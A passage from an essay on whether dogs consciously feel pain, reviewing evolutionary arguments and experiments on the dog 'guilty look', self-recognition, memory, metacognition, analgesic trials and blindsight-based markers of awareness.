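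Sober's discussion of chimpanzees shows how serious this problem is. People have beliefs about objects and about other minds, and Sober asks whether chimpanzees have both or only the first. Counting evolutionary changes cannot settle this, because each ability has to evolve at least once whether or not chimpanzees share the second. Pain may be in the same position. If conscious pain was added to an older unconscious circuit, the circuit and the feeling each had to evolve once, and the count is the same whether the feeling appeared before or after the human and dog lineages split. Behaviour that people can produce with or without conscious pain, such as a flinch, does not show which happened.

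The best reply is to look for behaviour that people produce only, or almost only, when they feel the injury. If dogs do the same things, and the behaviour is homologous (inherited from a common ancestor), a separate unconscious way of producing it in dogs would require an extra evolutionary change. This limits the argument considerably, because a yelp alone no longer gives the owner much evidence that the dog feels pain.

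The feeling might also have arisen in the human lineage after it split from the dog lineage, less than 90 million years ago, and the shape of the tree doesn't rule this out. But the likelihood argument still gives some support to the claim that dogs have the feeling when the count is tied. Humans have the feeling, so it arose either before the split or after it, and if it arose before, dogs probably inherited it. Learning that humans feel pain therefore raises the probability that dogs do, though perhaps not by much.

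Most of the evolutionary accounts reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put the origin of consciousness well before dogs and humans split from their common ancestor. Some trace it to the early vertebrates or further back. Among the narrower accounts, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey links it to warm blood, and so to mammals and birds. LeDoux confines the most advanced, self-knowing form to humans, but considers it plausible that other mammals have the simplest form. These accounts are speculative, and some start from what animals can do, so the owner cannot treat them as independent support.

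William James gave a reason to expect that pain in particular evolved early. He argued in 1890 that if pleasures and pains had no effects, it would be a mystery why burning hurts and breathing doesn't, rather than the other way round. Natural selection could explain why harmful things hurt, but only if pain has effects. Animals 90 million years ago needed to avoid burns as much as people do, so an early origin for pain is reasonable, although an unconscious mechanism could have met the same need.

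### Eyebrows and domestication

Some of the traits that persuade owners their dogs are conscious evolved long after the last common ancestor of dogs and humans. People domesticated dogs more than 33,000 years ago and have been choosing which ones to keep and breed ever since. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, dissected the faces of six dogs and four grey wolves. The dogs routinely had a distinct muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, where the wolves usually had only a few fibres, sometimes with a tendon.

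The team also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger stood in front of them. The dogs raised the inner eyebrow a median of ten times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. Twenty of the dogs were Staffordshire bull terriers, so the sample did not represent dogs in general. The movement makes the eyes look larger and more like an infant's, and it resembles one people make when sad. In an earlier study, shelter dogs that made the movement more often found homes sooner. Kaminski and colleagues proposed that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows, perhaps without realising it, and that the muscle evolved as a result.

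Later dissections count against the last part of that proposal. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, found the muscle well developed in all ten coyotes they examined, and suggested that grey wolves had lost it. de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found it in all twelve of their specimens from four South American species, whose lineage separated from that of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. The muscle is probably much older than domestication. Breeding may still have changed how dogs use it, since dogs' facial muscles have a higher proportion of fast-twitch fibres than wolves'. But de Souza-Junior and colleagues cite a study in which dogs raised their eyebrows more often when the setting was not social, and 94 per cent of the raises coincided with eye movements, so a dog with sad eyes may just be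 looking up.

There is better evidence that domestication shaped how dogs respond to people. Kaminski and colleagues review studies in which dogs used human pointing and gaze more skilfully than either wolves or chimpanzees. Unlike wolves, dogs look to a person when they cannot solve a problem. They also seek eye contact from an early age. Mutual gaze seems to raise oxytocin, a hormone involved in mother-infant bonding, in both dogs and people. Researchers have not found this effect between wolves and people.

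Breeding of this kind could make a signal worthless as evidence. If people kept the puppies with the saddest faces, the look would spread whether or not the dogs felt sad. It would also fail Sober's test of homology, because its likeness to a sad human face would come from human taste rather than a common ancestor. But selection can also favour a signal by favouring the feeling behind it. People who wanted affectionate dogs may have got dogs that gaze at them out of attachment, though the gaze alone does not show whether breeding favoured the attachment or only the gaze.

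A limp is much better evidence of how a dog feels than its eyebrow movements are, because dogs share limping with many mammals that people have never bred for company.

### What the dog's brain should be like

If a dog's limp and its owner's limp have the same inherited cause, the dog's brain should contain inherited counterparts of the human systems whose activity accompanies pain, and these should work in much the same way. The rest of the brain need not match, since 90 million years of separate evolution is long enough for many changes unrelated to pain.

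The prediction fails for the imagined dog. Sober works through a similar case, in which the owner's pain depends on a physical state P1, the dog's limp comes from a different state P2, and their remote ancestor had a third state, P0. Getting from P0 to both P1 and P2 takes at least two changes. No further change is needed whether P2 is a second way of being in pain or produces the limp without pain, because the difference in feeling comes with the difference in physical state. Both hypotheses therefore require the same minimum of two changes, and neither is simpler. The shared process had been the simpler hypothesis because a single mechanism could have evolved once and passed to both species, but the imagined dog lacks that mechanism.

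Not every physical difference can have this effect, because otherwise the argument would fail even between two people, whose brains are never exactly alike. Sober limits the point to relevant differences but gives no general rule for identifying them.

A tie is not evidence that the imagined dog feels nothing. Sober allows that P2 may be another way of having the same mental state. Functionalists would expect this, because they hold that the right causal organisation is enough for a mental state, whatever the creature is made of. But the owner's own pain no longer helps her decide whether the dog feels pain. She can study the dog only from the outside, as she would a creature from another planet.

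## Experiments on what dogs do

Experimenters can change one thing at a time and see whether a dog's behaviour changes. If they measure only behaviour, they will get the same result from the actual dog and the imagined one, so they cannot show that either dog feels anything. But such experiments can help test the first step in the owner's inference, from what the dog does to the state that makes it act that way, which owners sometimes get wrong.

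### The guilty look

Many owners think a dog feels guilty when it lowers its head and looks away after chewing a shoe. The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this interpretation in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009) by separating the misdeed from the scolding that usually follows it. She filmed 14 dogs whose owners forbade them to eat a treat and then left the room. Either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter took it away, and the owner came back and either scolded the dog or greeted it warmly. Dogs showed more of the look when scolded, whether or not they had eaten the treat. The look was most intense in dogs that were scolded but had not eaten it.

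Some owners reply that their dogs look guilty before anyone has found the damage. Julie Hecht and two colleagues tested this claim in 2012 by asking owners to judge from their dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food. The owners did better than chance, but they had seen how their dogs behaved in an earlier trial and may have relied on that instead. When the researchers counted only the owners who were most likely to be judging by the greeting, they found that these owners did no better than chance.

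In *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced …?*, Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015) ran a stricter version with 96 dogs in Croatia. They chose at random which dogs would get the chance to eat the food, usually a piece of ham. For half the dogs in each group, the experimenter put food back before the owner returned, in case dogs react to seeing that food is missing rather than to having eaten it. The owners watched their dogs in silence for ten seconds, then said whether they thought the dog had eaten the food. Owners thought so in 26 of the 48 cases where the dog had eaten it and in 26 of the 48 where it had not.

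Ostojić and colleagues point out that the experimenter stayed with the dog and sometimes tapped the floor beside the food, so some dogs may have forgotten the command or taken the tapping as permission. An automated version would remove this doubt. Dogs might also feel guilt but not show it in their greeting. But nobody has found a look that distinguishes a guilty dog from an innocent one, and owners who rely on the look are mistaken about what it means.

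The best explanation that doesn't involve guilt is that the dog is afraid of an angry owner. Hume's dog also needed no sense of having done wrong to expect a beating from its master's tone of voice. On this explanation, the owner should attribute fear to the dog instead of guilt, but it remains open whether the dog feels any emotion at all. A sceptic can explain the cowering as an unfelt defensive response, just as with the yelp. But if the dog does feel fear, an owner who mistakes it for guilt could do harm. *Owners’ Beliefs regarding the Emotional Capabilities of Their Dogs and Cats* (2023) warns that scolding a dog in this posture may make its fear worse.

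Inferring what dogs feel is hard partly because people read dogs' faces and bodies as if they were human. *Visual perception of emotion cues in dogs* (Correia-Caeiro, Guo and Mills, 2023) compares the two species in similar situations. Frightened people tend to widen their eyes and stretch their lips sideways, while frightened dogs tend to pant. The paper also distinguishes an emotion from the cues that go with it. A person can smile out of happiness or just to greet a stranger, so even in people an expression is an unreliable sign of a feeling.

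### Does a dog know itself?

To feel guilty, a dog would have to judge its own conduct. Other experimenters have tested for something simpler, whether dogs represent themselves at all. The best-known test is the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. He put odourless red dye on chimpanzees' brows without their noticing, and they used a mirror to examine the marks. Children usually pass between 18 months and two years of age. Dogs have not passed, although they can use a mirror to find food behind them.

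Dogs rely more on smell than people do, so in *Smelling themselves* (2017) Horowitz replaced the mirror with small tins of urine. The marked "reflection" was a dog's own urine with another odour added, and she measured how long the dog sniffed each tin. In her first experiment, 36 dogs with some practice at scent games sniffed their own urine for longer when it had the added odour, but they sniffed the added odour alone for about as long. That odour came from a diseased dog's spleen and may simply have interested them. When she repeated the test with 12 dogs and aniseed oil, the dogs sniffed the mixture for longer than either their own urine or the aniseed alone.

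Horowitz took this as a sign that the dogs recognised the odour as their own. A simpler explanation is that they noticed a change in a familiar smell. To help decide between the two, she suggested a control in which the odour is added to the urine of another dog in the household. If dogs found that just as interesting, familiarity would explain the result. The second experiment also had usable data from only 11 dogs.

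Even if dogs recognise their own scent, they may not recognise it as *themselves*. The biologist Marc Bekoff spent five winters moving patches of urine-soaked snow and found that his dog Jethro sniffed other dogs' urine more than his own. Scientific American's *Do Dogs Know Themselves?* reports that Bekoff credited Jethro with a sense of "mine-ness" but not necessarily of "I-ness". Gallup and James Anderson objected in 2018 that a dog which recognised its own altered scent should then have sniffed its own body, as a chimpanzee touches its own brow. Cazzolla Gatti, in *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back on animal consciousness*, replies that he had already reported this behaviour in his own 2016 smell test. Telling one's own scent from others' may not be rare, since Szabo and Ringler (2023), in *Geckos differentiate self from other using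 both skin and faecal chemicals*, found that geckos can do it.

Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, used a test that psychologists first gave to toddlers. A toddler sitting on a blanket has to get off it to hand it over. In the dog version, each dog stood on a mat and its owner asked for a toy tied to the mat. As a control, the experimenters fixed the toy to the ground, so getting off the mat would not help. Of the 54 dogs that began the experiment, 32 completed every condition.

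On the first attempt, 27 of the 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was tied to it, compared with 14 when the toy was fixed to the ground. With the toy tied to the mat, they also left sooner and more often still had the toy in their mouths. To test whether movement alone would make the dogs leave, the experimenters also tugged the mat under their feet with a rope, and only 5 of 49 dogs left. Lenkei and colleagues concluded that the dogs understood that their own bodies were in the way.

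A simpler possibility is that dogs might have walked themselves off the mat just by continuing to pull, because a toy tied to the mat gives way once the dog steps back, while one fixed to the ground does not. To rule this out, the team measured how soon the dogs' hind feet left the mat, which did not depend on how far the toy could move. Over all the trials, the hind feet left sooner when the toy was tied to the mat. But the team found no significant difference on the first trials alone, when dogs had the least chance to learn by trial and error.

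Several other experiments support the claim that dogs take account of their bodies. *Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle or opt for a shortcut* (2023) describes an earlier test in which dogs were slower to approach openings too small for them than openings they could fit through. According to *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception in pet dogs* (2026), many kinds of animals seem to be aware of their size. But an animal can steer through a gap without thinking about its body, much as people duck under a low branch while talking. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla) in Two Self‐Awareness Tasks* (2025) calls for several methods and cautious interpretation, because researchers have not yet separated the working model of the body that guides movement from an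 animal's idea of its body.

### Remembering and checking

People can often recall a particular event, such as this morning's walk, without having tried to memorise it. Psychologists call this episodic memory, and many think it involves reliving the event. In 2016, Claudia Fugazza, Ákos Pogány and Ádám Miklósi tested for it in 17 dogs that had learned to copy their owners' actions at the command "Do it!". The test had to be unexpected, so the researchers retrained the dogs to lie down after every demonstration, which was meant to stop them preparing to imitate. According to Scientific American, the researchers took it as a sign of surprise if a dog looked for longer when it was not told to lie down.

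Then, without warning, the owners gave the old command. Some dogs imitated an action they had seen up to an hour earlier. In a previous study, dogs that expected to imitate did much better, and nearly all of them succeeded after an hour. Fugazza thinks this difference supports her interpretation, because episodic memory also fades faster in people. Horowitz was less convinced. She told The Columbian she was perplexed that more than a third of the dogs failed after only a minute, because she would not expect only some dogs to have such an ability.

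The team next tested whether dogs remember their own actions. In *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs* (2020), Fugazza, Pongrácz and colleagues taught dogs to repeat a few actions on request, then unexpectedly made the same request after the dogs had done something spontaneously, such as jumping on a sofa. The dogs succeeded in 70 per cent of trials when the request came at once, and in 30 to 40 per cent after delays of up to an hour, according to *Dogs are aware of what they have just done, new study finds*, a statement from ELTE, the researchers' university in Budapest. Forgetting may explain only part of the decline. The command "repeat" becomes more ambiguous with time, as *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* (2024) points out, since a dog that has spent an hour wandering about has done many things it could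 repeat.

Both studies are good evidence that dogs can store information about a single event and use it later for a purpose they had not foreseen. MPR News' *Your dog remembers every move you make* (2016) reported that dogs may "relive" an experience much as people do, but the experiments could not show this. A dog could recall that its owner touched an umbrella without reliving the moment. Fugazza was more careful, telling the Guardian that her team calls the ability "episodic-like" because nobody knows whether dogs are self-aware (reprinted in Quartz's *Dogs have a similar kind of memory to the one that gives humans their sense of self*).

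In *Metacognition in dogs*, Belger and Bräuer (2018) tested whether dogs can tell when they are missing information. Two V-shaped fences stood side by side with their points towards the dog, and an experimenter hid a reward behind one of them. The dog chose one fence to walk round and got nothing if it chose wrongly. Before choosing, it could look or sniff through a narrow gap at the point of the V. In half the trials, a curtain kept the dog from seeing where the reward went. If dogs can tell that they don't know where the reward is, they should use the gap more often in those trials than in the others.

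The 48 dogs in the first experiment used the gap to check more often when they had not seen where the reward was hidden. They found it in 94 per cent of trials when they had watched the hiding and in 57 per cent when they had not. Even when they checked after the curtain had been closed, they chose correctly only 68 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, 24 other dogs also checked more often after a hidden baiting, but checking did not raise their success clearly above chance. The experimenters had predicted that the dogs would check more often for sausage than for dry food, but they did not.

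A dog might behave like this without knowing anything about its own knowledge, by searching until it detects a reward and stopping early if it already has a place to go. Belger and Bräuer reply that in about 5 per cent of cases the dogs checked the empty side and then went straight to the other, so they did not need to detect the reward before choosing. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but a dog could work out that a toy must be behind the other fence without representing its own ignorance. Earlier results were also less favourable, and *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (2020), a similar study of an Arctic fox, describes dogs' performance on such tasks as inconsistent. Better evidence would matter to someone who holds a theory like Carruthers's, on which a creature must represent its own mental states to have experiences, but so far the fence results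 give such a theorist little reason to count dogs as conscious or to rule them out.

### Pain, painkillers and mood

Vets face the owner's question about the thorn every day when they decide how much pain relief to give a dog after surgery. One tool they use is the short form of the Glasgow Composite Measure Pain Scale. The vet notes whether the dog is whimpering, whether it is licking or chewing the wound, how it walks, how it reacts to gentle pressure near the wound, and its posture and general manner. The vet scores each observation, for a total of up to 24 points, and considers further pain relief if the total is 6 or more. The owner of the dog with the thorn relied on several of the same signs.

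Vets cannot compare a scale like this with what their patients tell them, as doctors can. They can compare it with an experienced colleague's opinion, but the colleague may be misreading the dog too, as owners misread the guilty look. Painkillers provide a more independent check. If the scale measures pain, scores should fall more when dogs receive a drug that relieves pain in people than when they receive a placebo.

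Brown and colleagues (2008) reported such a trial in *Ability of the Canine Brief Pain Inventory to detect response to treatment in dogs with osteoarthritis*. The inventory is a questionnaire, adapted from one for human patients, on which owners rate how severe their dog's pain seems and how much it interferes with walking, running and climbing stairs. Seventy dogs with arthritis received either the anti-inflammatory drug carprofen or a placebo for two weeks, and the owners did not know which. Scores improved more in the dogs given carprofen.

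The placebo group is essential, because owners who hope for an improvement tend to see one. In *Caregiver placebo effect for dogs with lameness from osteoarthritis* (2012), Conzemius and Evans examined lame dogs that had received only a placebo. Owners and vets often reported that the dogs were walking better when a floor plate that measured the weight on each leg showed no improvement.

A drug trial of this kind gives good evidence that the owners' ratings track a state that plays the role of pain, but weaker evidence that the state hurts. Carprofen works largely by reducing inflammation, so fewer signals of damage leave the joint, and the dog would limp less whether or not those signals led to a feeling. Opioids such as morphine also act on the brain, and in people they often make pain less distressing even when some of the sensation remains. If a dog on morphine guards its wound less,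 that is a closer parallel to human relief. But morphine also makes dogs drowsy, and that alone may make them whimper less.

Drug trials have one advantage over the other experiments because they also test the mechanism. Carprofen blocks an enzyme that dogs and people share. If the imagined dog's joints worked differently from ours, as well as its brain, there would be no particular reason for carprofen to help it, and a vet might discover a difference that nobody could see by watching the dog on a walk. If only its brain differed, carprofen would help it just as it helps an ordinary dog, and the vet would not detect the difference.

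Lasting feelings are harder to measure than brief pain, and researchers have borrowed a method from the study of human moods. Anxious and depressed people tend to expect the worst when a situation is ambiguous. Mendl and colleagues (2010), in *Dogs showing separation-related behaviour exhibit a "pessimistic" cognitive bias*, looked for the same tendency in 24 dogs at two rescue centres. Each dog learned that a bowl on one side of the room held food and a bowl on the other side was empty, so it ran to the first and went slowly to the second. The experimenters then placed the bowl between those two positions. Dogs that barked, soiled the floor or destroyed things more when left alone also ran more slowly to the bowl in these ambiguous positions, as if they were less hopeful of finding food.

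This is called a judgement-bias test. It has an advantage over reading faces, because a dog that is trying to please its owner has no obvious reason to run at a particular speed to a bowl in the middle of a room. The result also fits what owners suspect about dogs that howl when left alone, that they are in a bad state more generally. But the dogs might just have estimated a lower chance of food, which a creature could do without feeling gloomy. Pessimistic judgements and low mood go together in people, and the argument works only if they also go together in dogs. In *Training pet dogs for eye-tracking and awake fMRI*, Karl, Boch and colleagues (2019) argue that we cannot tell from behaviour alone how dogs feel, or whether similar behaviour in two species comes from the same mechanism, and they give this as a reason for studying dogs' brains.

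### Which results bear on sentience

The evidence on pain and mood matters most for sentience. The experiments in which dogs remember an umbrella, get off a mat or look through a gap show flexible use of information, which is closer to access consciousness. A dog could do all of these things without any of it feeling good or bad. An injured dog that guards its leg, moves less and returns to its usual habits when it gets a painkiller is in a state that is bad for it, at least functionally, and that is the state an owner is asking about. The guilty look also bears on sentience, because the fear that probably explains it would be unpleasant if the dog felt it.

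Failing a test of self-recognition is very little evidence against sentience, partly because an animal may be able to recognise itself and still fail. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) argues that most experimenters have used marks that mean nothing to the animal, so it may see the mark and not care. The paper recommends repeating the test in most species with marks that matter to them. Some species may still fail, since marmosets marked with chocolate tried to eat it off the mirror. Having one kind of self-knowledge also doesn't guarantee having another. Dogs, rats and hooded crows all adjust to the size or position of their bodies, but none has shown that it recognises itself in a mirror.

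Pain also does not seem to require self-recognition. Babies younger than about 18 months generally fail both the mirror test and the test that requires them to get off a blanket, but hardly anyone would take that as a reason to operate on them without an anaesthetic.

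## What people can do without awareness, and tests built on it

People sometimes react to things they insist they cannot see, so a dog that looks through a gap or runs to a bowl may not consciously see what it is reacting to. These human cases are the best evidence sceptics have, because they come from the only species that can describe its own experience.

### Acting on what you cannot see

The primary visual cortex is an area at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. People who lose part of it go blind in the corresponding part of their visual field. They report seeing nothing when a researcher flashes a light there, but when made to guess where it was, some are right far more often than chance would predict. Psychologists call this blindsight. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, patients can also tell an X from an O and a moving object from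 a still one. Allen-Hermanson (2010) notes in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* that similar conditions affect touch, smell and hearing.

A patient known as TN lost his sight at 52, when two strokes 36 days apart destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. For *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues put barriers along a corridor and had him walk down it. He skilfully avoided them all, though tests had found no sign that he was aware of seeing anything.

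In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (2025), Birch has a sceptic cite TN's walk against people who infer experience from behaviour. The sceptic accepts that animals use their senses to guide complex behaviour, but denies that this is any evidence of experience. A dog that weaves between the chairs after a ball might always do such things without awareness, as TN did.

Unlike a dog, TN doesn't normally behave as though he can see. *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* reports that he uses a stick to find obstacles and needs someone to guide him. Other patients have to be coaxed into guessing, whereas a dog looks where it is going without prompting. Practice may explain part of this difference. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey recalls a monkey called Helen who seemed completely blind a year after a surgeon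 had removed her primary visual cortex. He played with her and offered her treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching out to touch a small flashing light, and seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts. Because Helen could not describe her experience, it is unclear whether she learned to make free use of blindsight or recovered some visual experience.

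Birch's more moderate speaker replies that blindsight is an abnormality and that nobody has shown people are generally driven by emotions they don't feel. This reply is fair when applied to the owner's question. TN's walk shows that vision can guide walking without awareness, but it doesn't show that a person could whimper, nurse a foot for a week and ask for aspirin without feeling any pain.

Unconscious perception also occurs in people with healthy brains. In a masking experiment, an image appears for a few hundredths of a second before a pattern replaces it. People say they did not see the image, but it still affects what they do. For example, a masked stop signal can make them hold back a movement.

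### Turning the objection into a method

Blindsight and masking also show what people find hard to do without awareness. If people can do something when they see an image, but can't do it, or do it much worse, when a mask hides the image, conscious perception seems to help with it. Such an ability is called a behavioural marker, and finding it in a dog would be some evidence that the dog perceives consciously. Andrew Crump and Jonathan Birch discuss several candidates in *Animal Consciousness: The Interplay of Neural and Behavioural Evidence* (2022), and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

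One candidate is trace conditioning, in which a signal stops before the event it predicts. For example, a tone ends, a puff of air hits the eye a moment later, and the learner comes to blink before the puff. In the late 1990s, Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that people learned this only if they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. If the tone was still sounding when the puff came, they learned whether or not they had noticed. So awareness seems to help people link events across a gap. But everyone in these experiments could hear the tone, and some were unaware only of the pattern, so the result is not quite about conscious perception. Dogs in Ivan Pavlov's laboratory learned across such gaps a century ago.

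In reversal learning, the experimenter rewards one of two choices and then, without warning, starts rewarding the other. Travers, Frith and Shea reported in 2018 that people adjust faster when they can see the cues than when a mask hides them. The only established difference is speed, so a dog that reversed its choices slowly would provide no evidence for or against awareness.

Overriding a primed response is a third candidate. In one word game, people complete the letters SPI without using a word that has just appeared on the screen. People who clearly saw the word SPICE avoid it and write something like SPIKE, but if a mask hid the word, they tend to write SPICE, so the hidden word influences them but they can't act against it. A 2014 review by Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer concluded that masked images affect only a limited range of responses that people have prepared in advance, whereas conscious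 perception lets people form new plans.

The evidence is most mixed for combining the senses, as when someone recognises by touch an object they have only seen. Palmer and Ramsey argued in 2012 that one sense can influence another only if the person is conscious of what the first sense is picking up. But Crump and Birch also cite three studies that point the other way. In one, Anat Arzi and colleagues taught sleeping people to associate tones with smells. Dogs seem to combine their senses too. *How do dogs think about their toys?* (Dolan, 2024) describes research suggesting that they remember a toy in several senses at once. Given the results from sleepers, this is weak evidence that dogs are conscious of the toy.

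Some kinds of learning clearly do not count as evidence of awareness. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side searched a screen for a hidden area, and a visual cue appeared when they found it. The cue helped them learn even when it appeared in the affected part of their visual field, so a dog that learns from a signal of reward gives little evidence of being conscious. However, the monkeys kept searching after a cue in the affected part, as though they were less sure of it, whereas they stopped after a cue in the unaffected part.

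Because any single marker may be mistaken, Birch proposed in 2020 that conscious perception helps with a cluster of abilities. An animal should get better at several of them together when it perceives something consciously, and worse at them together when it perceives the same thing unconsciously. He did not claim that all of these abilities require conscious perception. The proposal does not depend on a particular theory of how the brain produces experience.

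Researchers still have to decide which abilities belong in the cluster. In 2010 the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne suggested a way to do this called the natural kind method, which Mckilliam describes as repeated inference to the best explanation. Researchers start from what people report and note which abilities go with the reports. They then look for a process that would explain why those abilities occur together, and use it to remove abilities included by coincidence and to suggest new ones. Eventually they may have reason to overrule some reports. Shea and Bayne were interested in patients in a vegetative state, who report nothing but might still be conscious.

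The method works only if people are roughly reliable about their own experiences, though they needn't be infallible. Like the argument about eggs, it also works only if consciousness is a natural kind, because otherwise there would be no shared process to find by repeating the inferences.

### Blindsight in monkeys

In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested whether monkeys with damage to the visual cortex have blindsight or just poor vision. Because they could not ask the monkeys what they saw, they used two tasks, which Allen-Hermanson describes in detail. In the first, a light flashed in one corner of a touch screen and the monkey earned a reward for touching that spot. Monkeys without the visual cortex on one side succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the light was in the affected half of their visual field. In the second task, some trials had no light, and the correct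 response on those trials was to touch a large white square. The monkeys also touched the square when a light appeared in the affected half. Cowey and Stoerig concluded that, like human patients, the monkeys could locate lights they did not consciously see. In a follow-up, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), all three monkeys responded to clearly bright lights in the affected half as if nothing had appeared.

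Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly offered another explanation in 2006. The second task has a more complicated rule, and people who are keeping more in mind notice less at the edges of their vision. The monkeys might have seen the lights in the first task and missed them in the second because they were concentrating on something else. Allen-Hermanson accepts that the experiment doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it's unlikely. The monkeys could not recognise fruit or a model snake in the affected half even when they seemed to be attending to it, and a snake should be especially likely to catch a monkey's attention.

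Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, ran a better-controlled version with two macaques, which responded by moving their eyes. Both tasks used identical lights in the same session. When the monkeys had to choose between two positions in the affected half, they were right 94 and 92 per cent of the time. Allowing for lucky guesses, they must have located the light on about 88 and 85 per cent of trials. But when they could also keep their eyes still to indicate that there was no light, they looked at the light on only 51 and 58 per cent. Yoshida and Isa found no such shortfall when they showed very faint lights to the healthy half, so the shortfall did not arise simply because the lights were hard to see. It is also harder to blame on the second task being more complicated, because the same rules applied on both sides.

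The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has a more basic objection. When a patient says "I see nothing", we take it as a report of experience because the patient understands the question. A monkey touches a white square because doing so has brought it food, and unconscious information could guide that response just as it guides the other responses. Yoshida and Isa themselves describe the monkey's choice as an economic decision about how to get juice. If Heyes is right, the experiments show that monkeys have two kinds of visual processing and that the damage disrupts one, but not that either kind is felt. Heyes assumes, on what she calls non-scientific grounds, that many animals have experiences, and she objects only to the quality of the evidence.

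### Opposite responses to seen and unseen cues

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, looked for a task in which seeing a cue and failing to see it have opposite effects on behaviour. They showed 36 people two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was clearly visible, people soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When it appeared for only 17 or 33 thousandths of a second before a mask, they reported seeing no star and did worse than chance, because the star drew them to the wrong chest.

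Rhesus monkeys did the same. They learned to avoid a visible star, but when it appeared only briefly, they showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials. They chose correctly only 43.5 per cent of the time, below the score of about 50 per cent expected if they had taken in nothing. A second task measured the speed of eye movements. Compared with uninformative cues, visible cues made both species faster at finding the target and hidden cues made them slower.

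This reversal is more impressive than a simple drop in performance, because a faint cue might be expected to have a weaker version of a strong cue's effect, not the opposite effect. But a star that lasts a quarter of a second is also a much stronger signal, which could explain the learning without consciousness. The team addressed this with more tests on people. In one, they told some participants about the hidden stars partway through. Many then began to see the stars and did nearly as well as people shown visible ones, although the images had not changed. In another, people knew the rule from the start, so they had nothing to learn, and they still did better than chance when they reported seeing the star and worse when they didn't.

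Crump and Birch, in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, point out that all of this excludes the rival explanation only in humans. To exclude it in monkeys, we have to assume that their brains work enough like ours, and anyone who assumes that already has a strong reason to think monkeys are conscious. The assumption would be riskier for dogs. Crump and Birch mention that masked images do not reliably produce the human pattern even in rats, which are more closely related to us than dogs are.

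Other critics would not be satisfied even if the team had excluded signal strength in monkeys too. Yoram Gutfreund, in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024), calls the argument circular. The researchers rely on human reports to show that the task detects consciousness, but whether an animal that responds like a human also feels like one was the original question. This is the extrapolator's circle, though the charge is too strong if the human results serve only to suggest a hypothesis about monkeys, as Negro and Mudrik would allow. Robert Hampton makes a more useful complaint in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?* (2021). People learn grammar and complex movements unconsciously, so why should anyone need consciousness just to look away from a star? Until a theory answers that, the likeness between monkeys and people is one more correlation.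 (Hampton worries when his own dog yelps, and thinks it right to act on the worry while asking for better evidence in science.)

Crump and Birch suggest a way to deal with signal strength in any species. Experimenters could gradually lengthen the cue and look for a sudden change in performance, say at 50 milliseconds. They could then check whether the change occurs at the same point in trace conditioning, reversal learning and other tasks in which conscious perception helps people. A stronger signal might produce a jump in one task, but it would be a strange coincidence if it produced a jump at the same point in many unrelated tasks. A single process that helps with all of them would explain the shared jump better. Gutfreund could still reply that this process is unfelt, such as entry into working memory.

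### Is masked perception unconscious?

The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts the starting point that Heyes and Birch share. He argues that people who deny seeing something may have seen it faintly and been too cautious to say yes. Blindsight might then be a very degraded kind of conscious vision. Some patients report being aware of something in the blind region, though they say it is not like seeing. Yoshida and Isa report that G.Y., a much-studied patient, was biased towards answering "no" when asked whether a light had appeared, but the bias disappeared when he was told to guess if unsure.

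Masking has the same weakness. *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* explains that researchers can make it plausible that an image was invisible but can't prove it, because their test would have to detect every trace of awareness. The people who began to see the stars once they knew about them may have been faintly aware of them all along.

Caution cannot fully explain blindsight, however. Statistical methods can separate how well someone detects a light from how willing they are to say yes, and with these methods G.Y. was still worse at detecting lights than at locating them. *Measuring unconscious cognition* also describes masking experiments in which a change to the mask makes an image harder to identify but increases its effect on people's responses. If both depended in a simple way on one faint experience, they would rise and fall together. This argument requires two measures that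 move in opposite directions. Ben-Haim and colleagues had only one task for each comparison, so the argument does not directly support their result.

If Phillips were right, sceptics could no longer use TN to show that people perceive without experience, and it would be more reasonable for the dog's owner to treat the dog's use of its eyes as a sign of conscious sight. But the owner could no longer rely on the markers, since they depend on comparing conscious perception with unconscious perception in people.

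### What a test on dogs would need

Ben-Haim told Yale Daily News in April 2021 that his team had started the star task with dogs, at Yale's Canine Cognition Center, but that the monkey results came out first because monkeys learned the task quickly. The work on dogs was still going on at the time, and no published result seems to have followed. None of the experiments on guilt, memory or self-recognition in dogs compared a masked cue with a visible one.

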